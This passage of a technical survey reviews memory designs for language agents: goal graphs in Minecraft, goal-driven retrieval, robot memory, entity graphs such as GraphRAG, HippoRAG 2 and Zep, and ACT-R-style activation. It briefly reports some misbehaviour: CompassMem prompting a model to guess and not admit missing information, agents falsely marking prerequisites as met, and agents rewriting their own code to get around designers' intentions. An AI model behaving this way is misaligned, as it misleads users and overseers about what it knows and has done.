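| Gold (6) | 7.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.6 / 5.3 | 72.3 / 72.2 |
| Diamond (6) | 0 / 11.5 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 | 66.1 / 31.7 |
| Redstone (6) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 11.7 / 12.7 | 49.4 / 47.5 |
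| Armor (13) | 23.9 / 23.6 | 26.7 / 6.2 | 31.8 / 35.4 | 54.4 / 55.6 |

GoG had no real advantage on wooden items, where plans are short, but a very large one on gold and diamond items. GraphRAG often did no better than using no retrieval, and sometimes did worse. Leung, Wang and Shen explain that its search returns everything connected to a general entity such as stone, most of it irrelevant to the task.

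The experiment does not isolate the effect of the goal structure, though. The recipe graph had no access to the wiki, so it lacked facts such as which pickaxe can mine which ore. The experiment also did not test plain retrieval over the same pages, so it is unclear how well the agent would have done with a few well-chosen chunks. Both models are much weaker than current ones, which may be able to plan how to make a diamond axe without help. Minecraft is also among the best-documented games, and Leung, Wang and Shen plan to repeat the test with randomised item names.

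A separate test suggests that much of the benefit came from the software's arithmetic. The models, now including Qwen 2.5-VL, only wrote plans, and were scored on the share of plans that could achieve the task if carried out. Without the list of materials and quantities that the software computes from the graph, 14 to 37 percent of plans qualified, whether or not the model saw the goal tree. With the list alone, 95 to 97 percent did. Adding the tree to the list raised Llama's score to 100 percent but lowered Gemma's from 95 to 83. These scores probably favour GoG, because the researchers judged plans against its own goal tree.

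The noise test used the same kind of score. A language model rewrote the tidy recipe files as ordinary prose, and the researchers built a new graph from that prose and the wiki pages. The share of workable plans fell from 100 to 97 percent for Llama, from 98 to 95 for Qwen and from 83 to 66 for Gemma. In the new graph, some smelting goals no longer listed fuel, and some mining goals overstated how much the player would collect. The agent never played with this graph, so the effect on its success in the game is unknown.

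### Hand-written forerunners and the circularity objection

Planning researchers were breaking goals down like this long before language models. In a hierarchical task network, an engineer writes down every task, the ways of splitting it into smaller tasks, and the basic actions. A planner then keeps splitting a given task until only basic actions remain. Goal Net, another forerunner, represents an agent's goals as nodes and the routes between them as edges, and a learned policy chooses which goal to pursue next. Domain experts usually specify both kinds of model by hand, and a task network's plans are valid only if the network is complete and correct.

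GoG replaces the expert with a language model that reads documentation. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) raises an objection to its own approach that also applies here. The graph is needed because language models tend to put steps in the wrong order, yet a language model builds the graph. The paper proposes treating the extracted graph as a hypothesis. Software can check that it has no cycles, that every goal leads down to something the agent can do directly, and that the goals agree with the source documents. Experts can review a sample, or the whole graph where mistakes are dangerous. When a step fails in a way that contradicts the graph, the failure shows where to repair it.

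The objection is weaker than it sounds, because extraction is easier than planning. The model only has to read one recipe to record what an iron pickaxe requires, whereas planning a diamond axe from memory means keeping a dozen such facts in order and adding up the quantities. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model, produced a graph good enough for much better play.

The reply also has gaps. A smelting goal that omits fuel creates no cycle or dead end, so checks on the graph's structure would miss the error. Finding it requires comparing the goal with a source that mentions fuel, or having the agent try to light the furnace and fail. Leung, Shen and Ye have not tested repair after failed execution, and the current GoG does not change with experience.

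They consider the most dangerous failure to be the model marking an unmet prerequisite as met, which leaves the record of the agent's progress through the graph looking orderly. Their remedy is to require evidence from the environment, such as an ingot in the inventory, before the agent moves on from an important goal. Some robot systems already work this way. *ReflexMem* (2026), for example, describes a robot memory that normally issues a new subgoal only after a separate check confirms an event that changes the state of the task.

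### Using subgoals to tidy the agent's own history

Goals can organise the record of the task in progress as well as general know-how. The usual practice is to put every action and its result into the prompt, which soon fills with details of finished work. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HiAgent*, have the model set a subgoal before it acts. While it works on that subgoal, the prompt contains every action and result. Once the model judges the subgoal finished, it writes a summary that replaces them. If gᵢ is a subgoal, sᵢ its summary, and a and o are actions and observations, the prompt at any moment contains

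(g₀, s₀, g₁, s₁, …, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …)

Only the current subgoal gₙ appears in full detail. The model can call a function to retrieve the details of an earlier subgoal, for instance to find out why it failed. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots. The memory keeps an object's colour and location while the robot still has to find it, then replaces them with a short statement that the step is done.

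Hu, Chen and colleagues tested HiAgent with GPT-4 Turbo on five text-based tasks, including stacking blocks, mixing drinks and changing a tyre, with a limit of 30 steps. It succeeded 42 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the usual practice, and used 35 percent fewer tokens. To see whether the gain came just from setting subgoals, they also ran a version on the tyre task that set subgoals but kept all the old details in the prompt. The success rate was 10 percent with the usual practice, 40 percent with subgoals alone and 60 percent with the full system, so more of the gain came from setting subgoals than from removing old details. The scores on this task are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small set of problems, so the exact split is uncertain.

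### Searching backwards from the question

A question can also serve as a goal. *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (Liang, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes GOAL-MEM, which breaks a question into subgoals with blanks to fill and searches the store for each one. For the question about Norcem, the subgoals might be "project x depends on Norcem", "person y leads project x" and "person y works in city z". The first search finds Atlas, which fills in x. If the second subgoal still has no match, the model works out what information is missing and searches again, this time for the leader of Atlas. A language model checks that each value filled in is of the right kind, agrees with the earlier values, and follows from a retrieved record.

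Liang and colleagues ran GOAL-MEM, a goal-driven search, on top of eight stores. On LoCoMo, with the model Gemma 4 26B, it raised plain embedding retrieval from 62.4 to 79.4 percent correct, GraphRAG from 55.5 to 65.8, and RAPTOR, the tree of summaries, from 51.1 to 65.3. With GOAL-MEM, plain retrieval beat every tree and graph, and it did so again with GPT-5.4 mini. In this test, planning the search mattered more than organising the store. On LongMemEval the gains were smaller, and most of the stores scored too close together to rank.

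*Memory Matters More* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CompassMem, which combines subgoals with a graph of events. Edges join the events by relations such as cause and time order. For each question, a planner sets two to five subgoals and tracks which ones the evidence has met. Several copies of the model then move through the graph, always choosing as the next event the one most similar to an unmet subgoal. The search should stop when every subgoal is met. If the candidates run out first, the planner writes a new query for what is still missing, and the search runs for one more round.

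With GPT-4o-mini, CompassMem's average F1 on LoCoMo was 52.2, against 42.3 for plain retrieval and 47.9 for HippoRAG, the best of the other systems. Removing the subgoals lowered its scores. The stopping rule rarely worked as intended. The system met all its subgoals on 594 of 1,540 questions (38.6 percent), and the model stopped a path because it had enough evidence in 17 of 11,595 decisions. On the remaining questions, the model had to answer from partial evidence, with instructions to offer a reasonable guess and not to admit that information was missing. Each question took about 21 seconds. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that using subgoals with a flat store might have provided some of CompassMem's advantage, but Hu, Liu and colleagues did not test that setup.

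### Kitchens and robots

A goal often leaves out details that depend on whose home the agent is in. "Prepare a drink" does not specify which drink, which cup or where the cup is. *MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds memories from video that people recorded with head-mounted cameras in their own kitchens. It keeps separate stores for places, objects, activities, and the routines and preferences it infers from repeated activity. Given a goal, the model looks up a routine, then matches each step to that person's belongings. For "clean the washing-up bowl", it retrieves how the person washes a bowl, then finds the black bowl, the green sponge and the metal drying rack.

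Yu and colleagues scored plans on whether they had the right order, objects and preferences. On 153 tasks with no matching past episode, and with Gemma 4 31B as the planner, MEMORA scored 16.4 percent higher than the model with no memory, which was the best alternative because every other retrieval method made the plans worse. On tasks the person had already done on video, the version without inferred routines did best, presumably because the agent could follow the old episode. On new goals, the routines helped the two strongest of the four models and did little or nothing for the other two. All the data come from kitchens, and the robot demonstration covered only two tasks.

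Having the right subgoal can also make a large difference for robots. RoboMME is a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the robot must remember something it can no longer see, such as which container hides a cube. According to *Gamma* (2026), a robot policy given perfect subgoals succeeded 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for one trained without subgoals.

*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleARM, which works on the same tasks. The instruction determines what the robot tracks, such as a count of completed movements, a route or the location of a hidden object. Vision tools keep these records up to date. The software reads a record only when the next subgoal depends on it. If the record concerns an object, the software locates the object again in the current camera view. SimpleARM succeeded 67.2 percent of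 the time, compared with 44.5 percent for the best earlier method, which keeps a sample of past video frames.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one kind of record at a time. Without the route record, success fell by 68 points on the two tasks that use it and by less than one point on tasks where the robot kept such a record but never read it. When they let a model decide at every subgoal whether to consult the memory, overall success fell by 11.9 points, because the model sometimes retrieved old information and overwrote subgoals that needed only the current view. This is good evidence for the recommendation in the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) to retrieve only the information that the next decision lacks.

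### Where goals do not break down neatly

Crafting in Minecraft suits a goal graph unusually well because the recipes are fixed and fully documented, and success depends on doing things in the right order. Leung, Shen and Ye sketch similar graphs for deploying software, diagnosing patients and assembling devices, but they have tested the approach only in Minecraft. They expect it to do poorly on creative work, on tasks that depend on social judgement, and wherever the agent has to discover the goals by exploring. HiAgent's results fit that last expectation, since it raised success only from 5 to 10 percent in Jericho, a set of text adventure games that the player has to explore.

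Some procedures have clear steps but do not fit a graph without cycles. A programmer tests, fixes and tests again, and a doctor adjusts a dose until it works. Other steps are conditional, such as a test that a patient needs only if symptoms persist, but GoG treats every prerequisite as always necessary. It also retrieves only one chain of subgoals, even when there are several ways to reach the goal, and does not look for the most efficient one.

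Prerequisites also don't indicate urgency. Leung, Shen and Ye give the example of an operation that requires both stabilising the patient and reviewing the insurance. Neither depends on the other, so the graph allows either order unless someone adds a priority.

Subgoals help less when the hard part of a task is timing or fine movement. SimpleARM never stopped a moving cube at the right moment, while methods that gave the robot its last 16 or 32 video frames succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Inserting a peg as shown in a demonstration succeeded 4 percent of the time, and perfect subgoals raised that to 15.6 percent.

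## Entity graphs: how they are built, searched and kept current

Designers build entity graphs to answer questions such as who leads Atlas or where that person works. A goal graph doesn't help with these questions because it records how to do things. Each edge in an entity graph is a triple, such as "Atlas, depends on, Norcem".

Five systems show the main design choices. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, summarises clusters of related entities. LightRAG, from the same year, looks up entities and themes by keyword. HippoRAG 2 starts at the parts of the graph that match the question and spreads a score outward along the edges. These three grew out of search over document collections. Zep and Mem0 are commercial memory services for agents that talk to people. Because people's circumstances change, the designers of these two services put more work into replacing old facts.

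### Extracting the triples

To build the graph, a language model reads the text in pieces and lists the entities and relations it finds. In GraphRAG, described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a name, type and description for each entity, and a description and strength score for each relation. Zep gives the model one message at a time, along with the previous four to help it work out what words like "it" refer to. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to always extract the speaker as an entity and never create nodes for dates or actions.

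The graph depends on which model reads the text. Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, built HippoRAG 2's graph from 11,656 passages from MuSiQue, the multi-hop test. Llama 3.3 70B extracted 85,288 distinct names and phrases and 140,830 triples, or about 12 triples per passage. GPT-4o-mini extracted more names and phrases (101,641) but fewer triples (125,903) from the same passages.

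Models miss more entities when they process longer chunks of text. GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token chunks. Smaller chunks require more model calls, so Edge and colleagues added a step called gleaning, which let them use larger chunks without losing entities. The software shows the model its own list of entities and forces a yes or no answer on whether any are missing. If the answer is yes, it tells the model that many entities were missed and asks for the rest.

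Models also add information that isn't in the source text. One of the GraphRAG examples is a short news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and that has just listed on a stock exchange. In the extracted relation, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". The news item gives no end date for the ownership, and a company can list its shares while its parent keeps most of them. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the invented end date from the facts around it.

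Researchers disagree about how many errors in graph memories come from extraction. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), many now come from extracting entities and fewer from searching the graph. Gutiérrez and colleagues instead found that the search and the choice of starting nodes caused most of the failures in 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 had not retrieved every passage it needed. In only 2 percent of those questions, the graph contained nothing from the right passages within one edge of the starting nodes. This check is lenient, because a single nearby phrase is enough to pass it. The passages also came from an encyclopedia, and extraction probably fails more often on conversation, which is full of pronouns and half-finished remarks.

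### Merging names for the same entity

The model may write "Norcem" for one chunk and "Norcem AS" for another. The software then has to decide whether these are one supplier or two, and each system has its own rule:

| System | What the software does with a newly extracted name |
|---|---|
| GraphRAG | Merges it with an existing node only if the names match exactly |
| LightRAG | Merges identical entities and relations found in different chunks |
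| HippoRAG 2 | Keeps separate nodes, and joins them with a "synonym" edge if the similarity of their embeddings is above 0.8 |
| Mem0's graph variant | Reuses an existing node if its embedding is similar enough to pass a set threshold |
| Zep | Finds candidates by embedding and by keyword, then has a language model decide whether one of them is the same entity |

A strict rule leaves duplicates. Edge and colleagues consider this a minor problem for GraphRAG, because duplicates usually end up in the same cluster and one summary covers both. Duplicates matter more when a search follows edges. If the dependency is attached to "Norcem AS", a search that starts at "Norcem" won't find it.

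A loose rule merges different things. If the user also knows a designer called Tomas in Lyon and the software merges the two, the graph contains one Tomas who works in both Porto and Lyon, and only the original messages can show which Tomas works in which city. Zep lowers this risk by giving the model each candidate's summary and the recent messages as well as the names, but this takes more model calls.

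Synonym edges are a compromise that keeps facts about the two men on separate nodes, though a search can still cross from one to the other. HippoRAG 2's MuSiQue graph has 1.13 million synonym edges, eight times its number of triples, so most of the paths a search can follow exist because two names look alike.

### Links to the source, and nodes with too many links

A triple discards most of the sentence it came from, so most systems link it to the original text. HippoRAG 2 makes every passage a node and connects it to each phrase the model extracted from it. Zep stores raw messages as "episodes" and keeps links in both directions between messages and the facts extracted from them. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the value of such links on three sets of multi-hop questions. When they removed the passage nodes, recall (the share of the needed passages that appeared among the top five results)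 fell from 87.1 to 81.0 percent.

Conversations create a further problem because nearly every message involves one of the speakers, so the speakers' nodes collect many links. *GAAMA* (Paul, Sharma and Sareen, 2026) built entity graphs from the LoCoMo conversations and found speakers linked to as many as 336 other nodes. A search that reaches such a node has little basis for choosing which link to follow, and picking one of 336 at random would find the right one about 0.3 percent of the time. Zep always creates a node for each speaker, so its graphs should have the same problem.

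GAAMA, Paul and colleagues' own memory system, avoids hubs by having no nodes for people. It connects records through topics called concepts, such as an activity or an event. No concept in their LoCoMo graphs had more than 28 links.

### GraphRAG: reading summaries of the whole graph

Edge and colleagues designed GraphRAG for questions about an entire collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", which a few chunks cannot answer. After extraction, the Leiden clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves, and keeps dividing each community until no further split is possible. A language model then writes a report on every community, starting at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

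For the smallest communities, the software adds descriptions of entities and relations to the prompt, starting with the best-connected, until the prompt is full. It handles larger communities the same way if all their descriptions fit. Otherwise, it replaces the longest sets of descriptions with the existing, shorter reports on those parts of the community.

To answer a question, the software takes all the reports from one level, shuffles them and packs them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software drops the answers rated 0 and sorts the rest from most to least helpful, and the model uses them to write the final answer.

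The choice of level determines how much the model reads, because it reads every report at that level for each question. For podcast transcripts of about a million tokens, the top level had 34 reports totalling 26,657 tokens, while the lowest had 1,310 reports totalling 746,100. Reading a whole level suits a question about themes, but it is an inefficient way to find the one city needed for the Norcem question, and the city will be there only if a report happened to mention it.

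Reports also go out of date, because a new entity can change the communities they describe. Zep, which adopted community summaries, avoids a full rebuild for each new entity. It places the entity in the community where it has the most neighbours and updates only that community's summary. The communities gradually drift from those a full run would produce, so Zep still has to rebuild them periodically.

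### LightRAG: looking up entities and themes

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) replaces community reports with an index. While building the graph, a language model writes a short paragraph about each entity and each relation. LightRAG indexes each entity's paragraph by the entity's name and each relation's paragraph by several keywords, including broader themes.

A model extracts specific and broad keywords from a question. The software uses embeddings to match the specific keywords to entities and the broad ones to relations, then adds everything one edge away from the matches. The reader model receives the paragraphs for all these entities and relations, along with excerpts from the source text.

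For the question about Norcem, the specific keyword "Norcem" leads to the Norcem node and, one edge further, to Atlas. This route does not reach Tomas, who is two edges from Norcem, so the search has to find him through the broad keywords. A phrase such as "project responsibility" might match the relation between Tomas and Atlas, and Porto is one edge from Tomas. But the phrase would match the relation between Maria and Atlas equally well, and probably the relation between every other project and its leader.

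LightRAG saves computation by adding new documents without rebuilding its graph. It extracts a small graph from the new text and takes the union of its nodes and edges with the existing ones. This process doesn't remove outdated facts, so "Maria, leads, Atlas" and "Tomas, leads, Atlas" would both remain in the graph, with nothing to show that one replaced the other.

### HippoRAG 2: spreading a score along the edges

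HippoRAG 2 can reach nodes at any distance because it uses Personalized PageRank, a relative of the algorithm that first ranked pages for Google. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it as a random walk with regular restarts. Imagine someone who starts at Norcem and keeps moving. With probability d they follow a random edge from wherever they are, and with probability 1 − d they jump back to the start. A node's score is the share of the time they spend there in the long run. The scores satisfy

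p = (1 − d)s + dMp

Here p is the list of scores, and s is the list of starting weights, which are 1 for Norcem and 0 for every other node. M contains the chance of moving from each node to each other node. For example, Atlas has three edges, so the chance of moving from Atlas to Tomas is 1/3.

Take a graph with four edges: Norcem–Atlas, Atlas–Maria, Atlas–Tomas and Tomas–Porto. HippoRAG 2 sets d to 0.5, which turns the formula into five equations, with each name standing for its score:

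Norcem = 0.5 + 0.5 × Atlas/3
Atlas = 0.5 × (Norcem + Maria + Tomas/2)
Maria = 0.5 × Atlas/3
Tomas = 0.5 × (Atlas/3 + Porto)
Porto = 0.5 × Tomas/2

Solving them gives:

| Node | Edges away from Norcem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norcem | 0 | 0.553 |
| Atlas | 1 | 0.318 |
| Tomas | 2 | 0.061 |
| Maria | 2 | 0.053 |
| Porto | 3 | 0.015 |

Porto gets only a small score because a restart interrupts half of all moves, and in a larger graph it would have many competitors. Maria, the former leader, also ranks almost level with Tomas, the current one, who is ahead only because some of the walks that go on to Porto come back to him. If the store also contained Maria's city, the two would tie, and if it contained two further facts about her, she would rank first. The formula does not take time into account, and someone who led the project for years may well have more facts attached, so the method can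 favour the person who has left.

The full system reduces this problem by ranking passages and giving the reader model their original text. Suppose each session's record is also a node, linked to every name it mentions, and the walk still restarts only at Norcem. Session 2, which mentions Norcem, scores 0.155, session 3 scores 0.025 and session 1 scores 0.020. The message about the handover now ranks above the outdated one because it mentions more of the connected names, and its wording shows that Tomas replaced Maria.

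To choose where to start searching the graph, HippoRAG 2 uses embeddings to compare the whole question with every triple and keeps the five most similar. A language model then discards the irrelevant ones, and the names in the remaining triples become starting points. Every passage is also a starting point, weighted by its similarity to the question times 0.05 so that the names have more influence. If the model discards every triple, the software uses plain retrieval instead.

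Gutiérrez and colleagues give the example "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The surviving triples list Montebello and New York as birthplaces of Hort, a footballer. The search starts from these names and ranks a passage about the village of Montebello third. That passage contains the answer, Rockland County. Plain embedding search ranked a passage about Hertfordshire, an English county, third.

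Comparing the question with whole triples gave an average recall of 87.1 percent on the multi-hop sets. The first HippoRAG's method, which picked the names out of the question and looked them up, averaged 74.6 percent, although it did slightly better on one of the three sets. The language model's filter contributed less, as recall without it was still 86.4 percent. The filter can also hurt retrieval, and it had removed every triple in 18 of the 100 failures that the researchers examined.

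### Closing old facts

Graphiti, the open-source software that builds Zep's graph, handles outdated facts by storing four dates on every edge: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when Graphiti stored it, and when Graphiti marked it as closed. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related edges. If the new fact contradicts an existing one and their periods overlap, Graphiti sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date.

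Suppose the user mentions Maria's role on 3 March, then says on 12 June that Tomas took over on 10 June. The edges would be:

| Fact | True from | True until | Stored | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria leads Atlas | 3 March | 10 June | 3 March | 12 June |
| Tomas leads Atlas | 10 June | | 12 June | |

The agent can now say who led Atlas in April as well as who leads it today. The last two columns show why an agent asked on 11 June would still have named Maria. The first date is approximate because Zep's instructions are to date a present-tense fact from the message that contains it. The table would show Maria's leadership beginning on 3 March even if she had led Atlas for years.

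Closing an edge helps a search that skips closed edges. If the walk from Norcem skips the edge to Maria, the scores become 0.578 for Norcem, 0.311 for Atlas, 0.089 for Tomas and 0.022 for Porto. The walk no longer reaches Maria, and Tomas's score rises because the walk now has two edges out of Atlas instead of three.

Zep's own search instead combines embedding search, keyword search and a search of the nodes within a few edges, then reranks the results. Closed facts stay in the store, and when the search returns one, the prompt shows its date range. The reader model therefore has to infer from the dates that the fact about Maria no longer holds. Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that weaker models are bad at this. On LongMemEval questions about updated facts, Zep did slightly worse than putting the full history in the prompt with GPT-4o-mini and slightly better with GPT-4o, but the gaps amount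 to only two and four of the 78 questions, respectively.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, criticise Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves. Their system also stores start and end dates, but it first works out which period a question is about. It then ranks messages linked to facts from that period above the others, however similar the others are to the question. This should help most when the user names a period, because a question such as "Who leads Atlas?" indicates the period only through its verb tense.

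A model can close an edge wrongly by misjudging whether two facts conflict. "Tomas leads Atlas" could mean that Tomas now shares the job with Maria, but the model may close Maria's edge anyway. Graphiti also gives priority to the most recently added information, so a careless remark, or an old report that the user uploads late, could close the edge for a fact that is still true. These errors can be reversed because the closed edge and the original message both remain. If the ontology had a rule that each project has one leader, the model would not have to decide whether Tomas replaces Maria.

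### Add, update, delete

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of a memory system that handle outdated facts differently. The plain version stores memories as a list of short statements, without a graph. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation, and writes down any facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software fetches the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses one of four operations. ADD stores a new memory, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

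After session 3, the model would probably delete the memory that Maria leads Atlas. The store would then hold no conflicting statements, but the agent could no longer say who led Atlas before Tomas. A wrong deletion is also hard to undo, because the memory that would reveal the mistake is gone.

The graph variant uses one model to extract entities and their types, then produces the triples in another step. It never deletes a relation. When a new triple conflicts with an old one, a model marks the old one invalid. This is close to Zep's approach, with less detail about dates. To search the graph, the software can find the entities named in the question and collect the relations around them, or compare the whole question with each triple and return those above a set similarity. Chhikara and colleagues report an overall score only about 2 percent higher than the plain version's.

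Neither closing nor deleting helps with a fact that the model never extracted. Paul and colleagues extend GAAMA with a repair step that runs between conversations. A model checks whether the records retrieved for each past question were enough to answer it. If they were not, an agent searches the memory up to five more times from different angles. It stores an answer as a new fact only if a second model confirms that the cited records support it.

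On LoCoMo, the check flagged 224 of 1,540 questions, and the agent wrote 40 new facts, of which 22 matched the correct answer. Because only about half matched, the software gives these facts a low confidence score, so they appear in the results only when clearly relevant. On the 470 questions whose retrieved records changed, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.5 percent. That gain is small, and the test favours the method because the researchers scored the memory on the same questions the agent had used to repair it.

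### What a node should hold

Paul and colleagues also ran the clearest test of whether triples are the right thing to store. GAAMA keeps every message word for word and has a language model write self-contained facts from them, such as "On 10 June Tomas, who works in Porto, took over project Atlas from Maria". A bare triple store would split this into "Tomas, leads, Atlas" and "Tomas, works in, Porto", and might lose the date and the handover. GAAMA links facts to topics and to the messages they came from, and adds "reflections", general conclusions drawn from several facts.

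For the test, the researchers replaced the facts, topics and reflections with entity triples. They kept the messages, the search method, the 1,000-word prompt limit and the model that graded the answers. The average score fell from 79.1 to 76.1 percent, and GAAMA scored higher in nine of the ten conversations.

Nearly all of the loss came from questions about time, where the score fell from 74.3 to 61.7. Only 3.4 percent of the triples that reached the prompt had a date, compared with 52.4 percent of the facts. On other kinds of question, the two stores scored within about a point of each other. The triples scored slightly higher on multi-hop questions (73.2 against 72.4), where designers expect entity graphs to help.

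The experiment changed three things at once, so it cannot show how much of the loss is due to the facts alone. It also tested bare triples, which contain less information than what most of these systems store. Zep has its model write a detailed sentence for each relation and puts dates on the edge, while GraphRAG and LightRAG attach written descriptions. A Zep-style edge might have closed much of the gap on questions about time, but Paul and colleagues did not test one.

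The other comparison suggests that the text matters more than the links. Ranking GAAMA's records by similarity alone scored 77.8, still higher than the triples scored with graph search. Adding Personalized PageRank raised the score by 1.3 points, but the search gave PageRank only a tenth of the weight of similarity, so this was a modest use of the graph. Even so, a designer who can make only one improvement should probably store complete, dated statements and use entities or topics to index them.

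## Designs taken from the study of human memory

An entity graph organises records by the people and things they mention. Other designers draw on psychology, sorting records into events, facts and know-how and imitating processes such as forgetting and gradually turning experiences into general knowledge.

### Four kinds of memory

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about now. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. Someone who attended the handover of Atlas has an episodic memory of it, while a colleague who read the new staff list has a semantic memory that Tomas leads the project. Procedural memory covers skills such as riding a bicycle.

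AI researchers built these divisions into cognitive architectures, programs meant to imitate human thought as a whole. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best known, Soar. Its working memory holds perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Its procedural memory holds if-then rules, and on each cycle Soar compares the rules' conditions with working memory, ranks the possible actions and takes the highest-ranked one. Separate stores hold facts and past behaviour. ACT-R, another architecture, separates facts from rules and gives each fact a strength that changes with use.

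These programs became less popular in AI because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. Sumers and colleagues argue that language models remove both obstacles, and their framework, CoALA, applies the four kinds of memory to language agents. Working memory is the information that the software keeps between model calls and uses to build each prompt. Episodic memory holds records of earlier steps, and semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory the riskiest kind to change, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions.

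Language agents have kept the names for the kinds of memory more than the separation between them. Soar and ACT-R kept the kinds apart by design, so a rule could not corrupt the record of an event. In a language agent, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a skill, a fact and an event are often entries in the same store with different tags. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA has no separate rules for how long facts and events should last. A fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while the record of yesterday's conversation can fade unless it reveals a lasting pattern. According to *Procedural Graphs* (2026), procedural memory has been treated the least explicitly and is mostly scattered across prompt templates and scripts. Goal graphs like the one for Minecraft are an attempt to gather it in one place.

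### Activation in ACT-R

ACT-R calls the strength of a fact its activation. The base level depends on when the program used the fact:

B = ln Σ t^(−d)

Here t is the time since each use, the sum runs over all uses, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. A fact that the program used 1, 4 and 9 hours ago scores ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.33) = 0.61. One that it used once, 100 hours ago, scores ln(0.1) = −2.30.

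The contribution of a use halves between the first hour and the fourth, and halves again by the sixteenth. Old knowledge therefore fades slowly, and repetition has lasting value. If the first fact goes unused for another 100 hours, its score drops to −1.23, still well above that of a fact used once, 100 hours ago. ACT-R also adds a bonus for facts associated with the current goal and with what the program is perceiving. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) describes a variant in which a repetition decays faster if the fact was still highly active when it was repeated, which reproduces the advantage of spaced practice over cramming.

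Storing the time of every use is awkward in a large memory. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) keeps only a count of successful uses, n, and the time since a qualifying use, Δt, and adds a term for the memory's salience. Without the salience term, the base score is ln(n + 1) − d ln(Δt + 1). The two facts above would score 1.04 and −1.61, almost as far apart as in ACT-R. The paper calls this an engineering approximation and does not claim that it matches human cognition.

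Activation measures use, which is a poor guide to whether a fact is still true. Suppose the agent used "Maria leads Atlas" 200, 300 and 400 hours ago and heard once, 100 hours ago, that Tomas had taken over. The fact about Maria scores −1.72 and the one about Tomas −2.30, so the outdated fact ranks first. An agent that relies on activation needs some way to mark old facts as expired or replace them.

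### Generative Agents and reflection

*Generative Agents* (2023) used a simpler score. Its 25 characters lived in a simulated town, with GPT-3.5 choosing what each one did. The software kept a stream of observations for each character and ranked them by

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is stored, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The software rescales all three parts to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

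Unlike ACT-R's activation, this recency score depends only on when a memory was last retrieved, not on how often it has been useful. The rescaling also makes the effect of time depend on the rest of the store. In a store that goes back one day, a day-old memory has lost only 11 percent of its recency but is still rescaled to 0.

The system's best-known feature is reflection, in which the model draws general conclusions from observations. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model reads the 100 latest records and writes three questions that could be answered from them. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite the records behind them. The conclusions go into the same stream as the observations, so later reflections can build on them. For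 example, when the software asked a student called Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, the version without reflections picked the dormitory neighbour he met most often, while the version with reflections picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

To test what each part of the system contributed, the researchers had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were. The full system's TrueSkill rating was 29.89, against 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 with no memory at all. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character got 22.95. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, these ratings imply that people would prefer the full system to the version without reflections in roughly 69 percent of pairings.

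The ablation measured believability, not accuracy. One character said that a neighbour named Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Every version drew on memories from the same simulation, which had run with all the parts switched on. This evaluation therefore does not support the claim in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that behaviour broke down within 48 simulated hours without reflection. The researchers did not test the score without recency or importance, so the value of those parts is unknown.

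### Consolidation

In people, consolidation stabilises memories of experiences and works them into general knowledge. According to complementary learning systems, an influential theory, the brain has a fast system for storing individual experiences and a slow one for extracting what they have in common. An agent would do the equivalent if it noticed that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and stored "prefers day, month, year".

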